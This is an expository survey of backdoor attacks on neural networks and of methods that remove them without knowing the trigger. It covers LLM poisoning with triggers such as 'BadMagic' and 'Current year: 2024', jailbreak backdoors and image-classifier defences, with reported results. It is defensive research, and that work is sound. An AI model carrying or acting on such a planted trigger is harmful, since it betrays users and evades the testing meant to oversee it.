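# Removing backdoors from neural networks without a clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger

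## What a backdoor is and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has trained or edited into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a sentence structure or, for an image classifier, a small pattern of pixels. On all other inputs the network works normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Researchers first built these attacks against image classifiers and later adapted them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Language models give attackers more opportunities. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that attackers can poison them during pretraining on bulk text, during instruction tuning, during reinforcement learning from human feedback,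 and even through the examples in a prompt.

Anyone can download a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, usually without seeing the data it was trained on. A user who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it by changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the trigger no longer works but the model stays useful. The result is called a purified model, whether or not the backdoor is gone. Repair is harder when the defender doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

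### Planting a backdoor with poisoned data

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta with seven billion weights. When asked for ten things to take on a camping trip, the model lists items such as a tent, sleeping bags and a flashlight. When asked to summarise a passage, it apologises and refuses because the made-up word "BadMagic" appears in the middle of it. In another version of the attack, the same word makes the model begin its reply with "You are stupid!".

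To build such a model, the attacker starts from ordinary pairs of instruction and response, slips the trigger into some of the instructions, and swaps their responses for the refusal or the insult. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on the mixture, which means training an already trained model a little further. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, write the objective as

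$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda \, L_{\text{BD}}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b) \right]$$

θ stands for the weights, f for the model, (x_c, y_c) for a clean pair and (x_b, y_b) for a poisoned one. A loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and training lowers it. The factor λ sets how much the attacker's goal counts relative to ordinary performance. In practice, the attacker can fine-tune on the clean and poisoned data combined, and the share of poisoned examples then sets this balance instead of λ.

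The attacker needs both terms. Without the clean pairs, training could lower the loss by making the model refuse everything, and the attack would be obvious. A jailbreak backdoor, where the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, needs both for the same reason. For that attack, the BackdoorLLM training set contained 400 harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer, and 400 without the trigger and with the model's original refusal. A few hundred poisoned examples or fewer can be enough. With 100, "BadMagic" worked on 82.71% of test requests, compared with 87.88% with 400. Min and colleagues poisoned 500 instructions, under 1% of the 52,000 in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

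An attacker can also skip the training data and edit the weights directly. Most removal experiments, though, concern poisoned data.

### Attack success and utility

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. On the refusal task in BackdoorLLM, the poisoned Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 94.50% and refused 2.50% of instructions without the trigger. Before poisoning, both rates were below 0.5%.

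Utility is how well the model performs its normal task on inputs without a trigger. For an image classifier, it is the accuracy on clean images. For chat models, researchers mostly use MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers a second language model grades out of ten, or perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

A defence has to lower ASR and keep utility, and either figure alone can mislead. Suppose a backdoored model insults the user on 95 of 100 triggered prompts and answers 90 of 100 ordinary questions well. One defence leaves 3 insults and 88 good answers. Another scrambles the weights so badly that the model prints only random characters, so it gives no insults and no good answers. Judged by ASR alone, the second defence is better, at 0% against 3%. Real experiments can produce similar results. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and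 colleagues, 2026), applying BEEAR, a defence that perturbs hidden states, to a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B cut ASR from 83.84% to 8.08% but also cut the MT-Bench score from 5.30 to 1.59.

The meaning of an ASR also depends on the task. For jailbreak backdoors, Iwahana and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model does not refuse a harmful request containing the trigger, and they detect refusals by keyword. The scrambled model would therefore score close to 100%, while a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score zero. Their test has 99 requests, so a single answer changes the ASR by about one point. Some models also comply with most harmful requests before any poisoning. Mistral-7B did so for 84.47% of them in BackdoorLLM, and a backdoor defence cannot fairly be faulted for failing to lower that rate. A good control for such effects is a model trained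 by the same recipe without the poison and put through the same defence.

### The usual attacks

Experiments on language models draw on a small stock of attacks. Li and colleagues standardised five of them in BackdoorLLM, and Min and colleagues reused the same triggers:

- BadNets, whose name comes from an early attack on image classifiers, puts the single word "BadMagic" at a random place in the instruction.
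- VPI, short for virtual prompt injection, puts the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start.
- Sleeper puts "Current year: 2024" at the start, after the trigger in the *Sleeper Agents* study of backdoors that survive safety training.
- The multi-trigger attack (MTBA) gives each poisoned instruction one of these three triggers, chosen at random, so that any of them works alone.
- The composite-trigger attack (CTBA) scatters all three triggers through the same instruction.

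A trigger can be the style or syntax of a prompt rather than a telltale word. In a style attack, the whole prompt is written in the trigger style. Iwahana and colleagues, for example, rewrote requests in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. In a syntax attack, the trigger is a grammatical template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb.

These attacks vary widely in strength. On Llama-2-7B, VPI caused refusals on 98.99% of triggered instructions and Sleeper on 54.91%. On the insult task, Sleeper's success rate was only 5.08%, so a defence that lowers it to zero has removed little.

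### The defender's position

The defender has the model's weights and can run the model, inspect its internal activity and train it further. The defender also has a small set of trusted examples, called the clean set. It can be 100 instruction-response pairs, as in the experiments of Min and colleagues, or a few percent of the original training images for a classifier. The defender does not have the trigger, the poisoned examples or a clean reference model, which is a comparable model known to be free of the backdoor.

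Replacing the suspect model with a newly trained one is a poor option with so little data, because the new model would be less accurate. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive. It reached 92.32% accuracy when trained on the full dataset and 76.10% when trained on 64 clean examples.

Plain fine-tuning on the small clean set often fails to remove a backdoor. On the same task, Zhang and colleagues found that ASR stayed at 100% under all seven attacks they tried. They explain this partly by the fact that a small clean set holds mostly common words, so training hardly changes the numbers that represent a rare trigger word. Another, more general reason is that a backdoored model already does well on clean examples, so training on them changes it little, and none of that training targets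 its response to the trigger. Results vary with the training recipe. On the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on 100 clean examples brought ASR from 94.50% to 70.11% in BackdoorLLM, whereas Min and colleagues saw it rise to 98.45%.

### Knowledge that a method may quietly use

Authors use the phrase "no prior knowledge" fairly loosely, so it helps to distinguish four things a method can use: the trigger, the attacker's target response, the type of harm, and a clean model.

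NEEDLE, the method in Kim, Lampos and Drayson's *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (2026), requires no clean model or poisoned training data, but the defender must already know the trigger, which the paper assumes some other tool has found. The defender runs the model on triggered and ordinary prompts, averages its internal activity in each case, and takes the difference as a "backdoor direction". The defender then edits the weights so that the layers no longer write anything along that direction, while protecting four directions that carry the model's refusal of harmful requests.

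Tuning a method's settings to lower the attack success rate (ASR) also relies on knowledge of the trigger, because measuring ASR requires triggered inputs that a real defender lacks. Choosing settings by their effect on clean accuracy avoids this problem.

Defenders less often know the target response. Li, Xu and colleagues point out in *CLEANGEN* (2024) that SANDE, a defence that trains against a simulated trigger, assumes the defender knows at least part of it.

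Assuming that the defender knows the type of harm is a weaker assumption and easier to overlook. Iwahana and colleagues explicitly assume that their defender knows the attacker wants, say, jailbreaks, but does not know the trigger. When they used a defence built for insults against a jailbreak backdoor, removal became unreliable. CROW, the method of Min and colleagues, relies on the same knowledge less visibly. Its main setting was 5.5 against insults and malicious code and 11 against refusals, so a defender would need to know which harm to expect in order to choose the value.

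Several methods use a clean model, in different ways. In Fine-mixing, the defender downloads the original pre-trained weights, replaces a random share of the backdoored weights with them, and fine-tunes the mixture on the small clean set. A second step resets the representations of the 200 words whose representations changed most relative to their frequency. On the film-review task, average ASR fell from 100% to 16.64%, and accuracy fell from 91.70% to 89.53%. The method assumes that the poison entered during fine-tuning. If the attacker had also poisoned pre-training, the downloaded weights would contain a backdoor too.

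CleanGen leaves the backdoored weights unchanged but needs a second, reference model during generation. For each token, it divides the probability under the suspect model by the probability under the reference model. If the ratio reaches 20, it uses the reference model's token instead. The reference model need not be perfectly clean, as long as the same attacker has not compromised it. Two more recent methods require different resources. ProtoPurify, from *Plato's Form* (2026), uses a collection of paired clean and backdoored models. In *Lethe* (2025), the defender trains a clean model on a small clean dataset and merges it with the suspect model.

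Neural attention distillation (NAD), a defence for image classifiers, needs a small clean dataset but no clean reference model in its standard form, although Min and colleagues list it among the defences that rely on such models. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on the clean data to make a "teacher", which is only partly cleansed. They then train the original network on the same data, with an extra penalty whenever its attention maps differ from the teacher's. These maps record where in the picture each stage of the network is most active. With 5% of the clean training data, NAD reduced average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 37.36%. NAD lowered accuracy by less than three points.

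### Perturbation in place of the trigger

The defences at issue use two further tools, and both act on the network's internal workings. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list that the network holds for a token after a given layer is a hidden state. If h_ℓ(x) is the hidden state at layer ℓ for input x, and g(x, t) is the same input with trigger t added, then the trigger-activated change is the average difference over a set D of inputs:

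$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left[ h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x) \right]$$

Only someone who has the trigger can compute this, so it is useful to researchers who study backdoors but not directly to the defender.

Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises an unwanted property of the model. The total loss becomes L_task + α·R, where R measures the property and α sets the weight of the penalty. An α of zero gives plain fine-tuning, and too large an α lowers R but makes the model worse at its ordinary tasks. For language models, this training usually uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Both attackers and defenders use LoRA in these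 experiments.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to inputs, weights or hidden states that someone chooses to make a given loss as large as possible. The cheapest way to find one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number grows. FGSM moves every number by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

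$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

With a gradient of (0.4, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the loss rises by about 0.052. If the loss were exactly linear, no other perturbation within the same limit would raise it more.

Put together, the tools give a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D} \left[ L_{\text{task}}(\theta; x, y) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} R(\theta; x, \delta) \right]$$

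where D is now the small clean set. The inner step holds the weights still and looks for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that most disturbs the model. The outer step holds δ still and adjusts the weights so that the model withstands it and goes on doing its ordinary work. The defender alternates between them. Methods differ in where δ goes and in what R measures. In CROW, for instance, δ is a single FGSM step on the embeddings, and R measures how sharply hidden states turn from one layer to the next.

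The perturbation serves as a substitute for a trigger that the defender never sees, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. Starting from clean inputs, the inner search finds whatever disturbs the model most. That may be the response the attacker planted or an ordinary weakness, since small perturbations can also mislead networks that nobody has poisoned. Min and colleagues hold that their perturbations approximate the instability a trigger causes, and much of the case for these defences depends on whether they are right.

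## Experiments on image classifiers with perturbed inputs and weights

By 2019, researchers were using adversarial perturbation to approximate the missing trigger in image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a defence from that year, reconstructs a possible trigger and then prunes or fine-tunes the network to remove its effect. Two methods from 2021 combined the search and the repair in a single min-max problem. An attacker usually wants the classifier to give every picture with the trigger one chosen label, the target class. The experiments use three public datasets of small pictures: CIFAR-10, with ten classes of animals and vehicles; GTSRB, with 43 classes of German road signs; and Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes. Most networks are versions of ResNet-18, a standard classifier with about 11 million weights.

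The attacks differ mainly in what the trigger does to the image. BadNets stamps a small patch on it. Blend faintly overlays a second image, such as Hello Kitty, on the whole image. WaNet slightly warps the image. The input-aware attack (IAB) generates a different pattern for each image.

### Why fine-tuning on clean images often fails

A neuron in such a network computes

$$h = \sigma(w \cdot u + b)$$

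where u is the output of the previous layer, w the neuron's weights, b its bias, and σ a function that, in the simplest case, passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. According to Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, neurons that serve a backdoor are dormant on clean images, meaning that h is close to zero. The effect on training follows from the chain rule:

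$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \, \sigma'(w \cdot u + b) \, u$$

If w·u + b is negative, the slope σ′ is zero, so a clean image gives no gradient on w or b. The weights that carry h to the next layer get almost no gradient, because their gradient is proportional to h. Fine-tuning therefore leaves this part of the network as it was, and the trigger can still activate it.

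In real networks, a neuron can serve both the backdoor and ordinary recognition, and fine-tuning also changes earlier layers and therefore u. When Wu and Wang fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 networks on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, average ASR over six attacks fell from 97.6% to 12.4%, though the Blend attack still worked on 47.17% of images. Doubling the learning rate lowered the average to 3.0% but increased the loss of accuracy from 3.5 to 7.0 points. Fine-tuning can thus erase a backdoor if it changes the whole network enough. The later methods try to remove backdoors with less loss of accuracy.

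Fine-pruning, an early method from 2018, deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. In the same experiments, it left an average ASR of 21.3%, and 65.39% for the Blend attack. Low activity on clean images is weak evidence that a neuron is part of the backdoor, since neurons may be inactive for other reasons.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), Wu and Wang's method, looks for backdoor neurons by trying to activate them. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε. Suppose a neuron's weighted input w·u is 1 and its bias b is −1.1 on a clean image. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the defender can choose δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4, which raises the sum to 1.4 − 0.66 = 0.74, and the neuron fires without a trigger.

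Wu and Wang first applied such perturbations to three ResNet-18 networks: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an IAB backdoor. They searched for the δ and ξ that most raised the loss on clean images. At the same ε, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one and mostly misclassified images as the target class, whereas the clean network mostly misclassified them as other classes. The search therefore revealed the backdoor behaviour without using the trigger or the target class.

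To turn this into a repair, ANP gives each of the n neurons a mask m between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \left[ \alpha L(m \odot w, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta, \xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \right]$$

Here L is the classification loss on the small clean set, w and b now stand for all the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, the second lowers the masks of neurons that do harm when perturbed, and α sets the balance between the two terms. For each batch of images, ANP draws a random δ and ξ, moves them by one FGSM step, and updates the masks by gradient descent. After 2,000 rounds, it zeroes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves all other weights unchanged. A few hundred images can be enough because ResNet-18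 has only 4,810 neurons to mask.

With 500 clean images, ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, ANP reduced average ASR from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Without the perturbation, no mask came close to zero, and pruning enough neurons to stop the backdoor also damaged recognition of clean images.

However, a more thorough inner search did not always help. Against Blend with a small limit of ε = 0.1, one search step left ASR at 65.19% and ten steps left it at 0.90%. With ε = 0.4, one step left it at 0.46% and ten left it at 31.34%, even though ANP pruned more neurons. Wu and Wang argue that a large perturbation makes too many neurons look suspicious, so those that serve the backdoor no longer stand out. The most damaging perturbation is therefore not always the best substitute for the trigger. They recommend tuning the settings on a known attack before applying them to the suspect model,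 which works only if the two backdoors behave alike.

### I-BAU: one perturbation for many images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, perturbed the images instead. Their method, I-BAU (short for Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), rests on the fact that a typical trigger works on any picture. It looks for one pattern δ that causes errors on many clean images at once, and trains the network to ignore it:

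$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big)$$

θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ(x) for its output, x_i and y_i for the n clean images and their correct labels, and C for the largest allowed size of the pattern. The inner step raises the loss on the correct label because the defender does not know the target class. Neural Cleanse and similar defences search for a trigger for each class separately and assume that the attacker has targeted only a few classes. I-BAU needs neither the separate searches nor that assumption.

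The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding a pattern and training against it. When Zeng and colleagues tried this in 20 runs, ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the runs differed widely. They blame this partly on the standard way of building such patterns, which adds up perturbations made for single images that can cancel each other out. Another difficulty is that the worst pattern δ changes whenever the weights θ change, which ordinary alternation ignores. Ignoring this is harmless if the inner search has reached a true maximum, but in practice the search stops early.

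The implicit hypergradient corrects for the dependence. If δ(θ) is the pattern that the search returns, the full gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta H + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H, \qquad \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} H\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\delta\theta} H$$

The first term is the usual gradient with δ held fixed. The second accounts for how δ changes with the weights θ. Its formula comes from differentiating the condition for a maximum, ∇_δ H = 0, with respect to θ. When the search stops early, this condition holds only approximately, so the formula is approximate too.

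A scalar example shows what the correction does. Let H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 1. The best δ and the true gradient of the inner maximum are then both 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.8, the first term gives only 0.8. The second derivatives are −1 and 1, so ∂δ/∂θ = 1, and the second term adds θ − δ = 0.2. The sum is 1, which matches the true gradient. For a network, the matrix of second derivatives is far too large to invert, so I-BAU approximates the product with a few iterations of a solver.

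Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a small VGG network, an older design than ResNet, with 20% of the training images poisoned and 5,000 clean images for the defence. Averaged over seven triggers with a single target class on CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 99.6% to 10.5% and accuracy from 85.1% to 83.3%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give the target label about 10% of the time. They reported these results at the point where I-BAU's accuracy had dropped to about that of the best rival defence, but a defender would not have rival results to show where to stop. On GTSRB, after 100 rounds, ASR was between 0.2% and 5.1%, and accuracy rose in every case.

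I-BAU also worked with little data and with many target classes. With 100 clean images, ASR for one CIFAR-10 trigger fell to 4.00%, though accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. When seven triggers targeted seven different classes, average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.37% to 12.96%, and accuracy again fell by more than eight points. Setting the size limit C too low did more harm than setting it too high. For a GTSRB trigger of size 8.7, limits above that value worked well, and larger ones reduced accuracy only slightly, so the paper recommends a generous limit.

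### Shared Adversarial Unlearning

I-BAU's inner search can still return patterns unrelated to the backdoor. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the original backdoored network to filter them out. If a triggered picture of a cat makes the original network output "truck", the attack still works on the purified network only if that network also outputs "truck". A perturbed cat picture is no evidence that the backdoor survives if it misleads only the purified network, or if the purified network classifies it as a dog and the original classifies it as a truck. Training against such pictures lowers accuracy without helping to remove the backdoor.

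Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) therefore looks for perturbations that push both networks to the same wrong label. Wei and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{bd}} \le R_{\text{sub}} \le R_{\text{adv}}$$

R_bd is the ASR on the clean set, R_adv is the share of those images that the purified network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation, and R_sub is the same share after the irrelevant errors are removed. R_sub is a tighter upper bound on ASR than R_adv, so lowering it lowers the maximum possible ASR. The proof assumes that the trigger changes the image no more than an allowed perturbation can.

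In the practical version, each clean image x_i has its own perturbation ε_i. The inner step chooses

$$\epsilon_i^* = \arg\max_{\|\epsilon_i\|_\infty \le \rho} \; \frac{\lambda_3}{2} \Big[ \text{CE}(p_\theta, y_i) + \text{CE}(p_{\text{bd}}, y_i) \Big] - \lambda_4 \, \text{JS}(p_\theta, p_{\text{bd}})$$

p_θ and p_bd are the probabilities that the purified and the original network assign to the classes for the perturbed image x_i + ε_i. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the correct label y_i gets a low probability. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two networks agree exactly. The search thus looks for images on which both networks are wrong in the same way, with no pixel value changed by more than ρ. The outer step then solves

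$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \lambda_1 \, \text{CE}\big(p_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) - \lambda_2 \, \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_i \neq y_i] \log\big(1 - p_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i + \epsilon_i^*)\big) \Big]$$

N is the number of clean images, ỹ_i is the label that the original network gives the perturbed image, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The λs are weights. If the original network labels the perturbed image "truck" and the purified one gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If that probability drops to 0.1, the penalty drops to about 0.1. Shifting probability from "truck" to any other label lowers the penalty, so SAU does not require the purified network to label the perturbed image "cat".

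Wei and colleagues gave every defence 5% of the training data and set ρ to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, SAU cut ASR from 95.03% to 1.53% for BadNets, from 99.92% to 6.14% for Blend, and from 98.26% to 1.27% for IAB. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR for the same three attacks fell below 1%, and accuracy dropped by three to six points. The older methods did much worse in these tests than in their original papers. ANP left Blend's ASR at 84.88% on CIFAR-10, where Wu and Wang had reported 0.46%. I-BAU left BadNets' ASR at 98.31% on Tiny ImageNet.

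They also replaced each of SAU's two steps in turn with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet. With an ordinary search and SAU's penalty, Blend's ASR was still 69.22%. With SAU's search and ordinary training towards the correct label, ASR fell to 1.77%, but accuracy was 38.35%. The full method reduced ASR to 0.02% with 51.47% accuracy. The shared search therefore accounts for most of the drop in ASR, and the looser penalty helps preserve accuracy.

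After SAU, the ASR was low, so the attacker could no longer choose the network's answer, but the trigger still caused many errors. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly labelled only 64.89% of pictures with Blend's trigger, compared with 90.96% of clean pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 25.27% and 50.30%.

### FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning

Two other methods from 2023 rely more on regularisation than on imitating a trigger. The first, FT-SAM, comes from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a general training technique that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. In its basic form it solves

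$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

where L is the loss on the clean set, ε is now a change to the weights, and ρ is its largest allowed size. Each step first moves the weights uphill to θ + ε, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original θ. In a sharp valley the loss at θ + ε is high, so training moves towards flatter ground.

Wu and Wang observed that small changes to a backdoored network's weights make it misclassify images as the target class. FT-SAM penalises this sensitivity but retrains the weights, whereas ANP deletes neurons. FT-SAM may also get around the lack of gradient. A neuron that is inactive at θ can become active at θ + ε, because the perturbed earlier layers send it different inputs, and it then receives a gradient from clean images.

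Feature Shift Tuning (FST), by Rui Min and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CROW, has no inner search. It treats the network as a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, followed by a final linear layer that turns those numbers into labels. FST resets that final layer and trains the whole network with the loss

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \langle w, w_{\text{old}} \rangle \quad \text{with} \quad \|w\| = \|w_{\text{old}}\|$$

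Here w and w_old are the new and old weights of the final layer. Their inner product is large when they point the same way, so penalizing it pushes w away from the direction of w_old. Fixing the length of w stops training from lowering the penalty by making the weights huge. The features then have to shift to suit the new classifier, which is meant to break the link between the trigger's features and the target class.

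*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) tested both methods on ResNet-18 against six attacks, with 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.71% to 2.02% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On GTSRB, the average ASR after FT-SAM was still 34.09%, and the ASR for BadNets stayed at 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM brought the ASR below 0.4% for five of the attacks but lowered accuracy by roughly seven to nine points.

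FST's results depended on the trigger. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the attack success rate to 2.23% for WaNet and 0.98% for IAB, but left it at 100% for BadNets and 80.29% for Trojan, which both use visible patches. Perhaps the extractor had already placed pictures with a visible patch among real pictures of the target class, so that any final layer that labelled the real ones correctly would give the triggered ones the same label.

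### Which triggers fit badly

Choosing what to perturb means assuming something about the backdoor. I-BAU adds the same pattern to every image, which matches how BadNets and Blend work but not WaNet, whose warp changes each image differently, or IAB. Zeng and colleagues found that I-BAU still worked against both on CIFAR-10, cutting the attack success rate from 99.62% to 10.80% for WaNet and from 99.20% to 9.58% for IAB. In tests by Wei and colleagues, however, IAB still succeeded 63.36% of the time after I-BAU. A pattern that only disturbs the network in a similar way to the trigger can therefore be enough to remove the backdoor, but not reliably.

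SAU gives each image its own perturbation, so it does not assume a single pattern, but it still limits the perturbation's size. Wei and colleagues attribute their one clear failure, against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, to that limit. The largest change WaNet's warp made to any pixel in an image averaged 0.348 on that dataset, well above the allowed 0.2. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.172, and SAU succeeded. The limit cannot fully explain the failure, because SAU removed BadNets on both datasets even though a white patch on a dark background also exceeds the limit on the usual scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Iwahana and colleagues, using another implementation of WaNet, found that SAU cut the attack's success rate to 3.90% on Tiny ImageNet.

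Methods that perturb weights assume that the backdoor sits in unusually sensitive weights, which the defender can change without ruining the rest of the network, but they assume nothing about how the trigger looks. ANP depends on this most because it removes whole neurons. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Iwahana and colleagues, it cut IAB's success rate to 0.83% but left Blend at 91.12% and Trojan at 100%. Neurons shared between the backdoor and normal recognition could explain such failures, as could a badly chosen ε, since Wu and Wang's results changed considerably with the strength of the search.

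### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the network

The November 2025 method of Iwahana and colleagues works on the latent representation, the last hidden state before the final linear layer, instead of perturbing the image or the weights. A trigger can change the label only by changing this state, so a defender who could estimate the trigger-activated change there would not need to know the trigger itself.

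Their estimate rests on two expectations. The change should be small, because attackers keep triggers inconspicuous, but large enough to move any picture into the target class. For each class k they therefore look for the shortest vector s_k that moves every clean image into k:

$$s_k^* = \arg\min_{s} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top (\hat{x}_i + s) \ge 0 \;\; \text{for all } j \neq k \text{ and all } i$$

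x̂_i is the latent representation of clean image i, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. Each condition requires class k to score at least as high as class j. For example, take two classes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two images at (1, 3) and (2, 3), both currently in the second class. To move both into the first class, s must raise the first coordinate relative to the second by at least 2. The shortest vector that does so is (1, −1).

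Only the most resistant image matters for each rival class, so a network with C classes has C − 1 conditions, however many images the defender has. The problem is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software can solve exactly. The inner searches of I-BAU and SAU, by contrast, maximise a non-concave function and can stop at a poor solution.

The next step is to find the target class, whose s_k should be unusually short because training on poisoned images tends to move that class's boundary closer to the clean images. Iwahana and colleagues compute how many standard deviations each length lies from the average over all classes. On CIFAR-10, the target class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below average, while the lowest class in a clean network was 1.48 below. On Tiny ImageNet, a clean network had a class 2.45 below average, so they set the cut-off at 3.5 for that dataset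 and at 2.0 for the other two. The method identified the correct class for all six attacks on each dataset.

Finally, they fine-tune the network so that clean images keep their correct labels even after the shift:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \, \ell\big(\text{softmax}(W^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_p^*) + b), y_i\big) \Big]$$

ℓ is the classification loss, p is the class identified as the target, W and b are the weights and biases of the final layer, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and β sets the weight of the second term. With 5% of the training data, average ASR fell to 2.43% on CIFAR-10, 2.39% on GTSRB and 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points. The averages over six attacks on ResNet-18, as Iwahana and colleagues measured them, were:

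| Method | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.71% | 93.73% | 98.95% | 94.23% |
| ANP | 49.34% | 89.88% | 59.39% | 84.20% |
| SAU | 1.14% | 89.96% | 0.09% | 92.85% |
| FT-SAM | 2.02% | 92.86% | 34.09% | 94.57% |
| FST | 39.93% | 93.44% | 35.53% | 89.68% |
| Latent reconstruction | 2.43% | 92.24% | 2.39% | 93.94% |

These numbers do not support the authors' description of their method as consistently superior. To combine both goals they use the defence effectiveness rating, DER, which Wei and colleagues give as

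$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) + 1\big]$$

where ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in attack success and in accuracy, as fractions. The new method scored 97.90% on CIFAR-10, behind FT-SAM's 98.41%, and 98.00% on GTSRB, behind SAU's 98.62%. It was best on Tiny ImageNet, with 98.06%. On ResNet-50, a larger network that they tested only on CIFAR-10, it had the lowest average ASR at 1.73%, though FT-SAM and FST kept more accuracy. Its real advantage is steadiness, because it avoids both FT-SAM's failures on GTSRB and most of SAU's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Differences of a point or two in accuracy need caution in any case, since Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that such defences also cost never-poisoned twins between 0.13 points, for fine-tuning, and 5.70, for I-BAU.

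When Iwahana and colleagues skipped the search for the target class and trained against a randomly chosen s_k at each step, average ASR on CIFAR-10 rose only to 4.73%, but accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 58.88% to 53.81%. Knowing the target class therefore mainly helps preserve accuracy. When they used s_p to choose neurons for pruning, BadNets still had an ASR of 37.74% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images then raised the ASR back to 100%, which shows that a purified classifier can regain its backdoor.

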